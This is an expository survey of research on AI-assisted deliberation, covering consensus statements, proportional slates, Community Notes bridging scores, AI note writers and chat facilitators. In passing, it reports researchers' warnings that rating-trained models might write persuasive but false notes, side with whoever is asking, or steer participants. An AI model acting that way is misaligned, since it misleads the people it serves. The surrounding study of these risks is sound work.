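Tessler and colleagues write that the main opportunity lies in deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable", rather than in outperforming human mediators. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, they develop this argument around what the political scientist James Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Fishkin argues that any democratic method tends to achieve only two of three goals, which are counting everyone's voice equally, involving as many people as possible, and having those people think carefully about the issues. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require any discussion. An online forum lets many people discuss an issue, but organised interests may dominate. A citizens' assembly allows careful and fairly equal discussion, but only among a few hundred people at most.

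The 2026 paper opens with an example of lengthy public deliberation, in which patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. The researchers hope an AI mediator could give this kind of guidance quickly enough to be useful on many more issues.

The researchers base their argument about equality on the mediator's design. It picks a statement by simulated election, in which each member's predicted ranking counts equally, and the organisers can see and change the voting rule. Members also write in private, so nobody can talk over them, and they may feel freer to say what they think. The researchers accept that equal votes are of little use if the model predicts some people's preferences badly, as it might for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words.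 They propose letting participants see and correct the predictions.

A human mediator can only handle as many participants' opinions as one person can read and combine. For a model, the limit is how much text it can take in at once, which Tessler and colleagues estimate grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 1.5 could already have taken in a thousand opinions. But a single statement drawn from that many opinions would be hard to check. It might include views that no participant had expressed, or participants might approve it because it was short and bland.

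They propose working in stages. Suppose 1,000 residents deliberate about a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine produces a statement for each table. It then treats the tables as participants, combining them in ten clusters of ten, and finally combines the ten clusters. This takes 111 statements in all, and residents could inspect every one to see how their table's view was treated at each stage.

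Nobody has tested the scheme. Each table would be twice the size of the largest groups in the experiments. After the first stage, the machine would also be combining group statements, although it learned from short paragraphs written by individuals. A view held by two people at every table would have 200 supporters, but it might be reduced to a qualifying clause in the first stage and dropped by the third. The critique rounds might prevent this if the residents came back to write critiques at each stage.

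That condition may be hard to meet. Low and colleagues note that AI speeds up the mediator's work but does not reduce the participants' work, since they still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Some people may not want to take part at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, write of an "AI penalty" and a new divide over who deliberates. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, their survey of 1,850 people in Germany found that participants were less willing to join a deliberation that AI facilitated, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were responding to a description and had not seen any AI output. Most people who used the Habermas Machine reported that they liked the process and felt they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never reported feeling pressed to adopt a view. But these people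 had agreed to take part, and a large public exercise that put off sceptics would lose some of the equality it was meant to provide.

Tessler and colleagues suggest improving the quality of participants' thinking by adding an assistant that could answer factual questions from an agreed set of sources, or help people express their opinions before the group stage. They warn that such help could also steer people. They see the machine's statements as proposals for people to amend or reject, and they expect early uses in places such as neighbourhood associations, school boards and university governance.

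In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues also accept that people who never meet may not build the trust needed to carry out what they have agreed. But they argue that a policy usually affects far more people than the few who deliberated about it, and trust among those few does little for the rest. A method that included most of those affected might be worth some loss of personal contact. Whether trust or inclusion matters more probably depends on the purpose, since neighbours who must go on living together need trust more than the signatories of a party platform do.

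### Limits of the experiments and the search for replications

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. If the members' opinions are misinformed, the statement it writes may be too. Tessler and colleagues reduced this risk by vetting the questions, but a town council can't choose its disputes that way. The researchers recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process, with a balanced set of participants.

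Participants gave their final positions immediately after the discussions, so the experiments do not show whether the convergence lasted. They were also writing about national policy for a research study, and the result had no consequences, so they had little reason to exaggerate their views or hold out for better terms. Tessler and colleagues ask whether participants would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether experienced users might learn to manipulate the outcome.

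All the participants lived in the UK. The researchers see no reason to think the results are specific to the country, but they have not tested the machine elsewhere. They also did not measure how members felt about each other. Sætra regards this as a serious omission, because people can agree on a statement without gaining any respect for those they disagreed with. At the 2025 talk, according to The GovLab, Tessler described the approach as "minimally deliberative" and acknowledged that it loses emotional cues and bonding between people.

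The original team ran the assembly as a replication. As of late 2026, no independent team was known to have repeated the experiments with new groups of people. Other researchers have mostly reused the published data or rebuilt the machine and had other models judge its output. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), for example, uses the data to study ambiguous wording.

One of these rebuilt versions gave a result that fits poorly with the original. Blair and Larson ran the procedure on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and varied the number of candidate statements from one to 50. A simulated election has no choice to make when there is only one candidate, so adding more should help if the election is as valuable as Tessler and colleagues found. But the average perplexity score, where lower is better, was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. A second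 model's scores showed no clear improvement either. The difference from the original could be because the rebuilt version had no reward model trained on people's rankings, or because perplexity is a weak measure.

*Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a project by Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which more than 2,500 Americans discussed their beliefs and voted on propositions that AI had drawn from all their conversations. The participants were not asked to settle on one text, so the project does not test whether the Habermas Machine's results would hold in a group of that size.

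## Representing many views and rewarding approval across divides

The Habermas Machine gives each group one statement, which may leave out the views of members who reject it. Some researchers would instead publish a proportional slate, a short list of statements in which each sizeable body of opinion gets its share of places. Others, many of them connected with X (formerly Twitter), still choose single texts but favour those approved by people who usually disagree with each other. They call this bridging, and X already uses it to decide which fact-checking notes to show under posts.

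### Five places for 100 people

Suppose 100 residents discuss whether to close their high street to cars, and the council wants five statements that sum up what they think. Sixty want to close it, 20 want to leave it open, and 20 would close it only at weekends. Each resident approves only of statements that express their own view. If the council picks the five most approved statements, all five can express the view of the 60 and leave out the views of the other 40, because each statement from the 60 gets 60 approvals and no other statement gets more than 20.

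Proportionality gives one place to every 20 people, so the group of 60 gets three places and the two smaller groups get one each. The majority's three statements can still differ, for example if some of the 60 care mainly about clean air and others about safety.

Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's, picks out statements to represent different bodies of opinion, but it can choose only from what participants have written. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model write new statements, so that any possible statement could be chosen. They argue that ordinary voting handles open questions badly because someone has to fix the options in advance. The 2016 Brexit referendum, for instance, offered no intermediate option, although one might have had much wider support. A language model could write the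 missing options and predict from people's own words how those people would rate each one.

### What the guarantee promises

Fish and colleagues call their standard balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n people and k places on the slate. The process matches each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down). The slate fails if there is a group of people, an alternative statement and a rating level θ that meet three conditions:

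- The group has at least n/k members.
- Every member would rate the alternative at θ or higher.
- Every member rates the statement matched to them below θ.

The slate that gives all five places to the majority fails this test. The 20 residents who want weekend closures are enough people to merit a place, and all of them would give the highest rating to a statement of their view. Instead, the process has matched them to statements they reject.

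Matching the same number of people to each statement also protects the majority. Justified representation, an older standard without this requirement, would allow a slate with one place for the 60 and two for each group of 20. Under the balanced version, only 20 people can be matched to the majority's one statement. The other 40 supporters of closure would be matched to views they reject, so they would have a valid complaint. Only the 3–1–1 split passes in this example.

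Under this guarantee, a group of 19 has no claim to a place, and a group of 20 loses its claim as soon as one member has a good match, even if the other 19 do not. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger rule, under which a large enough group would have a valid complaint whenever all its members preferred the same outside statement to everything on the slate, but they showed that sometimes no slate can satisfy it.

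### Building the slate

The process uses two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query takes one person and one statement and predicts the person's rating. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. With 100 residents and r = 20, it looks for a statement that a group of 20 would rate highly, whatever the other 80 think. With r = 100, it looks for a statement that even the least satisfied resident could accept, which is closer to a consensus statement.

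In the high street example, the first generative query might return a statement in favour of closure. The process predicts everyone's rating, matches the statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and removes them from the pool. That leaves 40 supporters of closure and the two groups of 20. The process repeats these steps until it has filled all five places, which produces the 3–1–1 split.

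A proof by contradiction shows that this works. Suppose 20 people had a valid complaint because they would all rate one statement at 6 and their own matches lower. All 20 were still in the pool at the start of the round in which the first of them left, so the query must have found a statement that at least 20 people would rate at 6 or more. The process matched it to the 20 people who liked it most, including the one who left. That person therefore rates their match at 6 or more, which contradicts the complaint.

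This argument assumes that the language model answers both kinds of query perfectly, predicting every rating correctly and finding the best of all possible statements. Fish and colleagues accept that no current model does this, but they argue that the theorem will become more useful as models improve.

The generative query also has to take in everyone's opinions at once, which is a problem when the population is large. Fish and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee representation if the query can handle only slightly fewer than n/k people at a time. They also show that if people's preferences are not too complex, in a precise mathematical sense, the process can instead query random samples whose size does not depend on the size of the population. The sample size does grow with the fourth power of the number of places, so a slate of ten needs at least 16 times the sample of a slate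 of five.

### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion with 100 US residents, selected to reflect the country by gender and 2020 vote. The participants answered open-ended questions, summed up their position in three sentences and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view. The seven-point scale ran from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), with "well" in the middle.

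OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the queries. To test its predictions, the researchers hid one of a participant's ratings and had the model predict it from the rest of their answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o could write a good statement for a given set of people but was poor at finding people who might agree. The researchers grouped like-minded participants with a conventional clustering method, had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

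Three of the five final statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The other expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated all five, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

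A much simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the original participants' answers in one prompt and asked for five statements. With this slate, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented and three gave a rating below "well". The average rating was 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the full process. Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a complaint about either slate, using the other slate's statements as alternatives. The largest group had five members for the full process and nine for the single prompt, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. Abortion may have been an easy test, because its main positions are so familiar that a model could write much of the slate without reading the answers.

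For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a further check that does not depend on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation.

### PROSE and imperfect predictions

The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the assumption of perfect answers with limits on the model's errors. It also replaces the fixed number of places with a limit on the slate's total length. If 100 people share 100 words, any 20 of them together have enough words for a 20-word statement. The process first looks for statements that enough people would give the top rating, then lowers the required rating step by step until it has matched everyone to a statement.

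Their theorem allows for four kinds of error. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β points. The generative query may find a statement with only a fraction γ of the best possible support, and its supporters may like it up to δ points less than the query requires. The query may also search only among statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. These errors weaken the guarantee: a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large to have a claim, and its members' matched statements must all fall more than 2β + δ points below the level θ.

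Suppose predictions can be off by one point (β = 1), δ is also 1, and γ and μ are both 0.8. A group that would have needed 20 members now needs 32, and its members must all be more than three points short, which makes the guarantee weak on a six-point scale. Because β limits the worst prediction error, the average error of 0.93 in the abortion pilot implies a β of more than 1. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the 2β + δ shortfall in the worst case, but the process did much better than that in their simulations.

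They built a working version, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 patient reviews, two about a birth control medication and one about an obesity medication, and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates could be about 160 words long. The table compares PROSE with two single prompts to GPT-4o, one that included people's texts and one that gave only the topic. It shows how well people's statements represented them, as an average score from 1 to 6, and in brackets the share of 100 alternative statements that revealed a violation.

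| Dataset | PROSE | Prompt with people's texts | Prompt with topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 (19%) | 2.76 (65%) | 2.58 (68%) |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 (14%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.77 (41%) |
| Obesity medication | 3.39 (10%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.15 (19%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 3.06 (13%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average in every dataset, including against two further methods, but on the obesity reviews its lead over two of the four could be due to chance. GPT-4o, rather than people, scored these slates, using a different and more expensive prompt than the one inside PROSE. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two prompts' predictions were only weakly correlated. This makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one of the prompts predicts people's ratings poorly. Even PROSE's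 slates left some groups with valid complaints.

A slate of this kind would also give the council a fair picture of opinion but leave it to decide about the cars. For Maya and Tom, the flatmates who disagree about the energy bill, a slate with two places would only restate their quarrel. Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform decisions. Fish and colleagues deliberately have each statement express a complete viewpoint, because they expect other designs to produce vague, inoffensive statements. A slate does stop an organiser from hiding a disagreement behind such wording. But each statement is written for people who already think alike, so the process doesn't reward a proposal that could appeal to both drivers and pedestrians.

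### How Community Notes scores approval across a divide

Bridging rewards that kind of appeal. In X's Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if its score is high enough. Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since adopted similar systems.

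Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the scoring method. It counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that a given person will give a given note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater effect + note effect + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater effect captures how generous a person is in general. The two viewpoints are positions on a single scale, and their product raises the prediction if the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The system estimates all these numbers from the pattern of ratings, without being told what anyone believes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that negative viewpoints generally correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones to right-leaning patterns. The note effect is the approval that remains after accounting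 for viewpoint and generosity, and it serves as the note's score. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed notes that scored at least 0.40.

To see why praise from one side does not raise the score, suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all rater effects are zero, and raters have viewpoints of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ninety right-leaning raters call a note helpful and ten left-leaning raters call it unhelpful. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have approved it. The new formula has to fit both sides:

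right: 0.5 + note effect + note's viewpoint = 1

left: 0.5 + note effect − note's viewpoint = 0

The only solution is a viewpoint of 0.5 and a note effect of zero, so the formula classifies the praise as partisan no matter how many right-leaning raters add to it.

If there are no left-leaning raters, only the first equation applies, and many combinations would fit it. To choose among them, Wojcik and colleagues penalize large numbers, five times more heavily for note effects than for viewpoints. The best fit then attributes most of the praise to viewpoint and leaves a note effect of about 0.08. The table shows the result for four patterns of ratings.

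| Raters | Ratings | "Helpful" overall | Note effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right, 10 left | All on the right approve, all on the left reject | 90% | 0.00 |
| 100 right | All approve | 100% | 0.08 |
| 50 right, 50 left | 40 on each side approve | 80% | 0.30 |
| 50 right, 50 left | 48 on each side approve | 96% | 0.46 |

Only the last note would appear on the site. The real system works on the same principle, but it estimates every rater and note together, so its numbers are less tidy.

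Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In the April 2022 wave, people who saw a highly scored note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier wave, Democrats found the notes chosen by this method about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points more. In a separate experiment on the site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts. That experiment measured behaviour rather than opinion, but people like and share posts on their own, so it did not test whether notes help them cooperate with the other side.

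### Writing notes for the other side as well

For about nine in ten posts where someone has proposed a note, no note gets enough support to appear. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by combining existing notes into one with broader appeal.

Like the Habermas Machine, their system writes many drafts and predicts which one people will like. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, writes 100 drafts from the notes volunteers have proposed. A second model, trained on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings, predicts how each member of a simulated jury would rate each draft. The Community Notes formula turns these predictions into scores, so a draft scores well only if the predicted ratings show approval from both sides. The system discards drafts that are argumentative, express opinions or add new links, and picks the highest-scoring draft from the rest.

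In a survey, 42 Americans, split equally between left and right, compared these "Supernotes" with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Some of that advantage came from merging several notes, so De and colleagues had another 20 people compare Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same model. This group preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, which suggests that the simulated jury also helped.

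Using the survey responses, De and colleagues calculated an average note effect of 0.32 for Supernotes and 0.24 for existing notes. Both are below the display threshold of 0.40, even though the team had selected only posts where their model predicted the Supernote would pass it. The model therefore overestimated Supernote scores on average, at least for paid participants outside the platform.

The jury in this system only selects a draft. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same signal to train the writing model, an approach called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a note, and the formula would convert those predictions into an expected note effect, used as the reward. A note that pleased one side and annoyed the other would receive almost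 no reward, whereas a chatbot trained on individual approval can earn its reward by siding with whoever is asking.

The proposal leaves all the actual rating to people. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes depends on who judges the notes, not who writes them. They warn that too many notes could overwhelm the raters, and that a model trained to win high ratings might learn to write persuasive but false notes or settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach.

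The paper contains no training results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports training under the same name, but its signal comes from citations of scientific papers. A paper can receive many citations from one school of thought, so that signal does not necessarily reward approval across a divide.

### AI note writers on X

In mid-2025, X began letting outside developers submit notes written by AI, which volunteers rate the same way they rate human-written ones. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which presents the design, describes human contributors as the system's "ultimate authority". But eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

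Three studies compare how often X showed AI and human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 24 AI writers active over seven months. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied Collaborative Notes, a feature in which X's own model, Grok, drafts a note and revises it after volunteers rate it and suggest changes. They compared these notes with notes by AI writers and by people.

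| Study | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% (Collaborative Notes: 1.8%) | 9.0% |

The results for AI writers probably conflict because the studies cover different posts. AI writers can respond only to posts that users have already flagged, and notes on those posts may be more likely to succeed. Li and Bakker avoided most of this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts, and found that the AI notes were shown less often. But the AI notes tended to arrive later, so they collected fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), and the formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every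 note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, and the difference in how many notes would have been shown was too small to be reliable.

R Street Institute also calculates that 88.8% of AI notes that received a final verdict succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. That figure is weak evidence of bridging, because it leaves out notes that a separate filter had blocked for having one-sided support.

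Individual ratings show more directly whether the AI notes bridged the divide. Li and Bakker report that their AI notes received better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Their main equation implies that the advantage disappears at a viewpoint of about 0.55 on the right and that raters further to the right preferred the human notes.

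Raters were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased (15% against 22% among those who gave criticisms), and more likely to say the post had not needed a note (37% against 26%). The AI writer often took jokes and satire literally. It was prompted and had no training on Community Notes ratings, so its results do not test the training proposal. Most operators have not said which models their AI writers use.

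Collaborative Notes come closer to learning from a divided public, although the feedback changes only the note and not the model. De and colleagues analysed 211,850 pieces of this feedback and found that revision improved the drafts, and that notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating histories were associated with smaller gains. Yet only 1.8% of these notes reached the public, and a shortage of raters seems to be a major reason. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, compared with 23 for a human note, and only 41% of those who rated a first draft came back to rate the second. Collaborative Notes may also have dealt with harder cases, since 76.5% of the posts had no other notes.

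### Bland statements and overlooked divides

A fact-checking note can be neutral and still useful because it has a claim to correct and sources to cite, but a statement about what a group should do has neither. Suppose 48 of 50 people on each side approve of "We should work together for a pleasant high street", while 40 of 50 on each side approve of a detailed plan to close it at weekends. As in the earlier table, the first scores 0.46 and the second 0.30, so only the platitude would pass. Supernotes avoids part of this problem by discarding opinions, but a group statement usually has to express one. Nobody has yet shown how far training on this reward would push a model towards platitudes.

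The method also needs a long record of ratings. The 2022 version ignored people with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five because it could not reliably estimate viewpoints from less data. A platform with thousands of volunteers can meet this requirement, but a group as small as three flatmates cannot produce enough ratings. A designer could instead predict viewpoints from what people write, as the Habermas Machine predicts preferences, but the score would then depend on the accuracy of those predictions.

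Even with plenty of ratings, the formula can only bridge divides that it represents. Wojcik and colleagues used a single viewpoint scale because adding a second barely improved the predictions (the error fell from 0.076 to 0.073), though they expected to add more scales as the number of contributors grew. One scale may be enough to predict most ratings but still miss a disagreement that matters a great deal to a few people.

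Suppose two of the 50 people on each side of the high street debate use wheelchairs, and all four reject a closure plan that removes the disabled parking. Everyone else approves. Support is 96% on both the left and the right, so the formula gives the plan a score of 0.46. The 2022 version could have excluded the four from the count, because it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. That rule was meant to exclude careless or malicious raters, but it could also exclude people who often dissent for good reasons. A proportional slate with five places would not help these residents either, since four people out of 100 are too few to claim a place.

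## Helping people talk to each other without writing their conclusion

The four wheelchair users in the high street example might do better in a meeting, where they could tell their neighbours what losing the disabled parking would mean for them. Some people want a model to facilitate conversations like that. It might suggest more considerate wording, ask a quiet member to speak or point out an option the group has overlooked, but it would leave the decision to the members.

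### Suggested rewordings in arguments about guns

In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,574 people, pairing Americans who disagreed about gun laws to chat online (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

Before the user sent a message, the assistant offered three rewordings meant to keep the message's position on guns. One restated the partner's main point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The user could send or edit any of these, or keep the original. The assistant first offered rewordings when the user wrote more than four words, and then on every second turn. Users accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

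Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the conversation, meaning how much they felt heard, understood and respected. They also answered questions about "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to respect political opponents in general, not just their conversation partner.

The person without the assistant benefited most. People whose partner was offered rewordings at least once rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, and their reciprocity was about 2.5 points higher. After four offers, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The assistant's users did not report a better conversation, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. Neither person's views on gun policy moved any more than in unassisted chats. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because they wanted to improve the conversation without persuading anyone.

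When the team contacted participants again nearly three months later, it found no trace of the effects. The 6-point figure also comes from a smaller set of people, since only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the intended length. And the surveys measured whether people felt understood, not whether their partners had understood them. A user can accept GPT-3's restatement of the other person's message without reading that message any more carefully.

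### A chatbot conversation before the discussion

A facilitator can also help before the group meets. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. About a third of the groups' members then spent seven minutes talking individually to a chatbot. Another third reflected on the same questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed its policy by text for ten minutes, without AI.

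The chatbot was Gemma 4, an open Google model, with a long prompt instructing it to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It could ask how the policy would work step by step, or raise one competing consideration. It had to reply in two or three sentences, without praising or criticising anyone's position.

To compare the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. It has seven parts:

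- how actively people engage with the conversation
- how fully they give reasons
- whether those reasons appeal to the common good or to narrower interests
- respect for the groups that the policy affects
- respect for other people's demands
- respect for counterarguments
- efforts to find common ground.

A message such as "I'm against it" scores low. One participant scored well by accepting that facial recognition had advantages, objecting that scanning everyone in public was "too wide a dragnet", and suggesting targeted searches with warrants instead. The index does not measure whether claims are true or whether the group reaches a good decision.

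Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who had watched the video. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups who had reflected in writing, and writing alone brought no detectable improvement. The benefit came from groups whose members had started on different sides, where the effect was 0.38 standard deviations. Among groups without opposing views, scores were about the same in all three conditions.

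Gemma 4 also scored the messages. This is a possible weakness, because people who had just talked to Gemma might have picked up habits that it rates highly. Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported a slightly better understanding of the other side's reasons than people in either of the other conditions. Most such differences disappeared during the discussion as the other participants caught up. Written reflection made people less confident that they understood the policy, but their positions were slightly more extreme than those of people who had watched the video.

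The chatbot had more effect on when people revised their opinions than on how far they moved. During the seven minutes, 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. Over the whole session, the average change was nearly the same in all three conditions, at 0.73 to 0.79 points on a 7-point scale. During discussion, the distance between the most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. This suggests slightly more convergence with the chatbot, but the researchers tested each reduction separately and did not report whether the reductions differed reliably.

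### Pooling what only one person knows

Groups can also fail because a member never mentions something important. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each person receives part of the information and the group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know. In practice, groups spend too much time discussing what everyone already knows.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a task of this kind with 138 groups of three. Each group had to hire one of three candidates for an academic post. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, including publications and citations. Each member also saw the ratings for two attributes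 that nobody else could see, such as teaching and mentorship. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person could see.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole group, counting each rating once | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore starts with a different favourite, and the group can identify A as the best only by sharing private information.

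In two-thirds of the groups, a facilitator that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat. Every ten seconds, the system checked for new messages. If there were any, GPT-5 gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of three possible interventions:

- **A summary** scored higher when members were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves.
- **A nudge** scored higher when someone had been silent for the last eight to ten messages, or had not mentioned any specific attribute.
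- **An objection** scored higher when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives.

The scores fell if the facilitator had recently done the same thing. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of up to 75 words. The system then checked the chat again and, if someone had written in the meantime, discarded the message and started over so the facilitator would not respond to an outdated conversation.

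Without a facilitator, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With one, they did so in 52 of 92 groups (56.5%). The size of the benefit is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. The team excluded 48 other groups under rules set in advance, mostly because someone had not cast a final vote. Part of the rise may reflect a greater willingness to agree, since success required a unanimous vote and facilitated groups were more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose.

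The facilitator did not know any of the ratings at the start, but it could help with the substance of the discussion as well as keep order. Its prompt included the names of members' private attributes, so it could ask members about subjects they had information on. Its summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so the facilitator could do the final count for the group once members had revealed enough.

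An earlier experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose the best of three cities for a sporting event. Each group had OpenAI's GPT-4o as a facilitator, an untrained human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
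|---|---|---|
| Members' first impressions | Each favoured a different candidate | All favoured the same wrong city |
| Timing of the AI's messages | When GPT-5 judged one useful | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed |
| AI knew who held which kind of information | Yes, at least in part | No |
| Best choice, no facilitator | 32.6% (unanimous) | 31% (majority) |
| Best choice, AI facilitator | 56.5% (unanimous) | 23% (majority) |

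GPT-4o got people to share more. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without help. But their choices were no better. Only 23% chose the best city, even though the facts that members mentioned favoured it in 63% of the groups. Without help, 31% chose the best city, a difference that could easily be chance. Human facilitators did not reliably improve the choices either.

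Several of the differences in the table could explain why only one facilitator helped. First impressions seem especially important, because one member in the hiring task already favoured the right candidate and could argue for them, while nobody in the city task initially favoured the right answer. Alsobay and colleagues also limited their facilitator to what they call process interventions, such as managing participation and organising information, as distinct from content interventions, in which a facilitator gives its own judgement or recommends an option. The facilitator's objections in the hiring task were partly content interventions, because it named a rival candidate and argued for them from the facts already discussed. That may have improved the choices, but it also gave the model more influence over the decision than a facilitator limited to process interventions would have had.

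### Private messages or a shared assistant

Half of the facilitated hiring groups had one assistant that wrote to everybody in the group chat. In the other half, each member had their own assistant, which followed the group chat but messaged only that person. Both arrangements led to the right choice in 26 of 46 groups.

The two kinds of assistant may have worked in different ways. Groups with a shared assistant revealed an average of 2.3 private ratings of the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private assistants revealed 1.9, which was not reliably higher than without help. But they repeated widely known information about half as often as unassisted groups, once the researchers adjusted for the length and breadth of the discussion. Córdova and colleagues suggest, based on an exploratory analysis, that private assistants may have helped people make better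 use of the information they had. The two kinds of assistant did not differ reliably from each other on either measure.

Participants rated the shared assistant higher than private assistants on all eight questions about their experience, and seven of the differences were statistically reliable. The largest difference was in how much they felt they were collaborating with the assistant. Some people with private assistants disliked that each member received different messages.

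However, a shared assistant can embarrass people. In the city experiment, GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants found this helpful, but one said it felt "like it singled me out", which a private nudge would avoid.

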